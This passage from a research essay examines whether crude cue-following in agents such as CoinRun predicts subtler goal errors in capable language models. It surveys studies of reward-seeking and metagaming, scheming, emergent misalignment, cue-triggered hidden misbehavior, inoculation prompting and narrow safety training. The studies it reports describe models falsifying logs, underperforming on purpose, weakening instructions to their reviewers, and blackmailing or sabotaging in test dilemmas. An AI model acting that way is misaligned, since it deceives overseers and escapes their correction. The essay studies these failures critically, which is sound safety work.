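Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks worth a point each. On 980 of them, the grader rewards what the designers want, and on the other 20 it rewards a persuasive wrong answer. A model that always does what the designers want earns 980 points, while one that correctly predicts what the grader will reward, and does that, earns 1,000. If the designers correct the grader on those 20 tasks, both models earn 1,000. The correction removes the second model's advantage, but training still gives it no reason to stop predicting the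 grader. The adversary of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which looks for levels where an agent scores below the best possible score, would find none.

Conflict cases penalize a reward-seeker that guesses wrong about what graders reward, but it can improve its score by correcting the guess. Suppose a model flatters users because it believes graders like flattery, and its developers add cases that penalize flattery. The model could learn to care whether its answers are true, or learn that graders dislike flattery in situations like these. Both lessons fit the new cases, but they lead to different behavior when the model believes nobody is grading it.

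Højmark and colleagues' method avoids this problem in testing by giving the model a false belief about the grader. It would be less useful for training, because a model rewarded for ignoring what it had learned about the grader could conclude that the information was wrong.

There is some evidence that safety training can leave reasoning about graders in place. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the released model, which had gone through safety training.

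| Test | Samples with metagaming, before and after | Samples with misbehavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On a third test, an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large improvement on the log-falsification test could mean that the model learned to be honest for the right reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on related experiments, reports that some alignment training at least doubled how often a model recognized tests.

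In real use, metagaming seems to be much rarer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

When both rules earn the same reward, which one a model learns depends on other influences, including the tendencies it already has, so it won't necessarily become a reward-seeker. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for obeying company rules, but only in monitored tasks. The gap between monitored and unmonitored obedience grew sharply in a model they had first given certain goals, but mostly did not grow in one without them. Developers may therefore have more influence over which rule a model learns by shaping its tendencies before this kind of training than by adding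 cases to the training.

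## Does crude cue-following predict subtler errors of goal?

Anyone who watches the CoinRun agent run past a coin can see that it has the wrong goal. A more capable model's error could be much harder to see. For example, the model might aim to get its work approved, and do good work only where a reviewer would notice the difference. People who cite CoinRun as a warning about such models may be relying on any of three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that one mechanism produces both kinds of error, that a model with the crude error is more likely to have the subtle one, or that the behavior of small systems predicts that of large ones.

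### Does one mechanism produce both?

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue for a common mechanism, in which human feedback rewards looking good as well as being good, so a model can learn either. In an experiment they cite, people rewarded a policy for grabbing a ball with a claw, but it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp.

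They then discuss *situational awareness*, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as what its supervisors check. A model without this ability exploits flaws in the feedback openly, as the claw policy did, while a model with it could limit its exploits to cases where it predicts that nobody will notice. Even if supervisors penalize every error they catch, training still rewards the ones they miss. On this view, the pressure that produced the claw trick will produce subtler tricks as models improve.

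The same answer can follow a crude cue and contain a subtler fault. In another cited experiment, researchers gave language models prompts in which the correct answer to every earlier question was "A." The models gave wrong answers that fit this pattern and justified them with plausible reasons that never mentioned it, so someone reading only the explanations would not have found the cue.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann are mainly concerned with models that plan, that is, choose actions by predicting whether they will bring about a favored outcome. They leave open how far ordinary trained networks do this. The CoinRun agent, which walked through a permeable wall and kept going right, may not have planned at all.

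Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue more generally, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, that training strengthens whatever computations in a model led to rewarded behavior. They call a computation a "motivation" if it favors actions that it predicts will lead to some result X, and they use the word only to predict behavior. A motivation gains influence if pursuing X tends to earn reward in training, whether or not the designers wanted X.

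Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Some tests are wrong. An agent that only wants correct code therefore earns less than one that also passes the wrong tests and pleases the reward model. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum, or close to it:

- seeking reward itself, or something closely tied to it
- *scheming*, which means seeking reward in order to be deployed and pursue a long-term aim
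- a patchwork of narrower motivations, each of which earns reward in some situations

A schemer and a patchwork can look the same in training, but afterward the schemer would try to gain power, while the patchwork might behave much as it did before.

Going right in CoinRun is a simple case of a narrow motivation that earned full reward. In both crude and subtle cases, reward narrows down the candidate motivations, and what Mallen and Shlegeris call the "implicit prior" determines which of the remaining ones the model learns. This prior includes habits a model learned by imitating text and any tendency of training to favor simple or fast computations. For the maze agents, it included the salience of colors and shapes.

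One reply is that capable models differ in kind from a maze agent because they understand what people meant. The CoinRun agent could not have learned from its experience that the coin was the point of the game. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of what people want when they ask for something, and its developers may also train it on a description of the behavior they intend. "Do what they meant" could then be the most salient rule available. Mallen and Shlegeris include this possibility among their priors. They also think many current models finish training without trying some of the reward hacks that would have worked, so their behavior stays closer to what they learned from text.

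The reply is persuasive when feedback is correct but ambiguous. A model that understood the point of CoinRun would lose no reward by collecting the coin, so even a modest tendency to do what people meant could be enough to make it pursue the intended goal. The reply is much less persuasive when the feedback is flawed, because doing what people meant then earns less than the maximum reward. Understanding people also helps a model predict what a grader will reward, and o3 became more responsive to its grader over a stretch of training meant to make it more capable.

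A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the selection argument leaves out how a system's motivations might change when it reflects on them. A maze agent does not reflect in this way. The common mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect that a capable model can pass its training with the wrong goal, but a poor guide to which goal that would be or how often it would happen.

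### Does one error make the other likelier in the same model?

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that harmless-looking shortcuts can grow into a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. They sort exploits into four levels: surface features such as length, faked reasoning, weaknesses of the grader, and tampering with tests or tools. These levels classify behavior by what the model exploits, and it would take separate evidence to show that a model at one level tends to move to the next.

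Some of that evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Models that had learned to reward-hack in a realistic training setup also began to misbehave in other ways. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many others.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried two countermeasures. The first, safety training on chat-style prompts, eliminated misbehavior in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the misbehavior remained in some tests where the model acts as an agent. The second, *inoculation prompting*, involves telling the model during training that hacking is allowed. It reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

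Their explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and permission to cheat breaks the association. If that is right, errors spread because of what they imply about the character of whoever makes them. People don't associate overlong answers with malice, so a chatbot's error of writing them might not spread at all.

But training a model on harmless behavior can also make it behave harmfully in other ways. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art. They measured how often it gave false answers to factual questions, gave harmful answers to open ones, was willing to disable monitoring, and was willing to frame a colleague. The average of these four rates rose from 0.03 to 0.49.

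The effect was also easy to reverse. Training on 2,000 harmless examples brought the average back to between 0.05 and 0.08. This worked about equally well whether the examples taught correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge, or how to recognize the model's own summaries. The wider misbehavior was either shallow or still present in situations the tests did not cover.

These experiments show that some narrow faults cause wider ones in the same model. That finding is close to the claim at issue, but the narrow faults studied were reward hacking or strange opinions, not reliance on a cue such as length or color.

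Redwood Research's informal report *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a subtler fault in current models. AI agents that launch other agents to review their work sometimes give the reviewers instructions that make the reviews much less critical. The report tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to downplay problems, learned in training. A tendency learned this way would be the kind of link between crude cue-following and subtler errors that the claim needs, but one researcher's impressions can't establish it.

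### Misbehavior that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether countermeasures remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They trained models, mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on bad examples together with a countermeasure, then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip," 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, although the user had not asked for a recipe.

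Other experiments used insecure code as the bad examples. The cue was an instruction to put the answer in a Python template, except in the last row of the table, where it was a remark that the user was preparing to teach a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
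| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | close to 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | close to 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in harmless data mostly hid the problem. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the problem appeared in under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers without the cue. Training on harmless chats afterward worked much better. The problem then remained in 0.41% of answers, or about ten in 2,400, which is weak evidence that it lasts.

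Inoculation prompting can also create a cue. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the same format as the 90 answers, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained new copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." These copies nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it.

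The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," also brought the claim back at a substantial rate. A model that reacts the same way to an instruction and its opposite is responding to the wording rather than the meaning, much as sentence-pair classifiers responded to word overlap. Here the crude cue determines when a much broader fault appears. But the results varied greatly between training runs, and after training with a different instruction, only very similar wording brought the claim back.

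Two changes made inoculation work better in tests where models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, it gave misaligned answers to the open questions 21.6% of the time under the original instruction. After it trained on its own wrong answers, the rate was 11.6%, and it gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite instructions. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only a small part of the improvement.

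Inoculation may have worked well for MacDiarmid and colleagues because their models trained on their own output and reasoned in writing. Dubiński and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not test reinforcement learning. Their results do show that a low rate of misbehavior in tests is weak evidence that a model has no such fault, unless the tests include cues from its training.

### Do small systems forecast large ones?

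In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model in which successful training on some questions ruins performance on others. They used Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, and easy multiple-choice questions that each began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B."

The researchers wrote answers for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the reverse. Each character gives their name first, so it is easy to tell which one the model is imitating. After training on 375 questions, each answered by both characters under both labels, the model imitated each character about half the time.

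Next, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers, but only on questions labeled A. It learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Rewarding it only under label B had the opposite effect.

Alice's share of the answers roughly doubled, so accuracy under label A should have too. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to always taking the model's most probable output, which magnifies small differences between the characters' shares. When they sampled outputs at random in preliminary runs, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

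They describe the model as a mixture of fixed policies:

π(y | x) = sum over i of wᵢ × πᵢ(y | x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, πᵢ is one policy, such as Alice's, and wᵢ is its share. Training changes only the shares. Each share is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), where ηᵢ is a number that training adjusts at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R).

In this formula, rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and R is the average for the whole mixture. So ηᵢ rises for a policy that earns more than average, and rises faster if the policy already has a large share. A policy that earns more than average can still lose share to another whose η rises faster. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears, and that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead.

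The starting shares can therefore determine the outcome. Suppose the model had also learned to imitate Carol, who answers correctly under both labels. If training uses only label A, Alice and Carol earn the same reward and Bob earns none. The table shows the results of the equations until Bob's share falls from 50% to 1%.

| Starting shares | Final shares | Questions labeled B that the model answers |
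|---|---|---|
| Alice 30%, Carol 20% | Alice 82%, Carol 17% | falls from 70% to 18% |
| Alice 20%, Carol 30% | Alice 17%, Carol 82% | rises from 80% to 83% |

The same training on the same questions can thus badly damage the model's behavior under label B or leave it almost unchanged. In the real experiment, the researchers wrote the examples so that Alice started with half the answers and no character like Carol existed. The fall to zero shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens, since that depends on whether ordinary training produces models with an Alice and no Carol. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to examine models that nobody had built to fail. Barzdukas and colleagues make no claim about frequency and don't expect their models to closely resemble natural failures.

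The effect also occurred in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the failure once researchers have built the policies in. These results don't show whether larger models are more or less likely to acquire such policies by themselves.

In a version with dates, training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks but not on 2026 or 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance only on those. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would always see improvement, but the model would still do badly on the next year's tasks.

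Researchers can test whether small results predict large ones by repeating an experiment at larger scale. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) did this with a study by Tice and colleagues, who had trained models on invented documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. On multiple-choice questions related to the documents, models chose the better action about 75% of the time after reading about good behavior and about 60% after reading about bad behavior.

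OpenAI trained models similar in size to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 230,000 documents of one kind or the other, then gave them its usual training in reasoning. The difference on the multiple-choice questions was in the same direction but smaller. In more realistic chat tests, neither kind of document had a consistent advantage. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on none of these documents.

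The earlier result therefore predicted the direction of the effect on similar questions, but it predicted realistic behavior poorly. OpenAI changed the later training as well as the models' size, so size may not explain the difference. Results on surface cues don't show a steady trend with size either, since larger models did better with missing images but not with unfamiliar sentence patterns.

### Safety training that stays narrow

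Large production models also show a milder version of what happened to Gemma, in which training improves behavior on the cases it covers and does little elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time.

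| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training a model to copy good behavior in thousands of very similar cases helped surprisingly little. Training on similar dilemmas with better answers nearly eliminated misbehavior in the tests but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice did best overall on an older version of those audits, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma in its training data.

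Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on dilemmas resembling the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better is more effective than only demonstrating good actions. To prepare the advice data, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the answers clearly mattered, but rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

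In a story about a dilemma over sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model then relied less on its safety training and more on what it had learned from fiction about AI systems.

Training on invented documents worked better here than in OpenAI's experiment. Documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither can be assumed to hold generally.

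Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. But there is also evidence that safety training can carry over more widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These steps are modest compared with the gap between a maze agent and a frontier model, but they show that narrow results aren't inevitable.

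### What would a direct test of prediction need?

A direct test would measure how strongly each of many models follows crude cues, use the results to forecast subtler errors, and only then look for those errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47 independently trained models, or about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. There are too few frontier models, and those from one company share too much data and training to count as independent. Researchers could afford to train enough small models, but the results might not apply to large ones.

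A forecast of subtler errors based on crude cue-following would also have to be more accurate than one based on general ability. If more capable models make fewer errors of both kinds, the two will be correlated even if nothing else links them.

The subtler errors are harder to measure. Tests for them would have to include cues from each model's training data, since Dubiński and colleagues' models looked safe when tested without those cues. The tests would also have to distinguish between motivations that lead to the same behavior in ordinary cases. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises the possibility that training improves a model's test results without changing its motivations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model's written reasoning may help less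 than it used to. Researchers could check their tests on models whose hidden policies they already know, like Barzdukas and colleagues' Gemma.

Even if crude cue-following predicts subtler errors, it may not contribute to them. To find out, researchers could train pairs of models that differ only in whether their early training included cases where the cue and the goal conflict, such as short correct answers beside long wrong ones. Both models in a pair would then get the same further training. If relying on crude cues contributes to subtler errors, the models that saw the conflicting cases should make fewer of them.

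None of these studies included either test. MacDiarmid and colleagues came closest to the experiment with pairs, but they started from reward hacking. Brown and Young predicted numerically what agents would pursue, but only for simple agents choosing between colored shapes in mazes.
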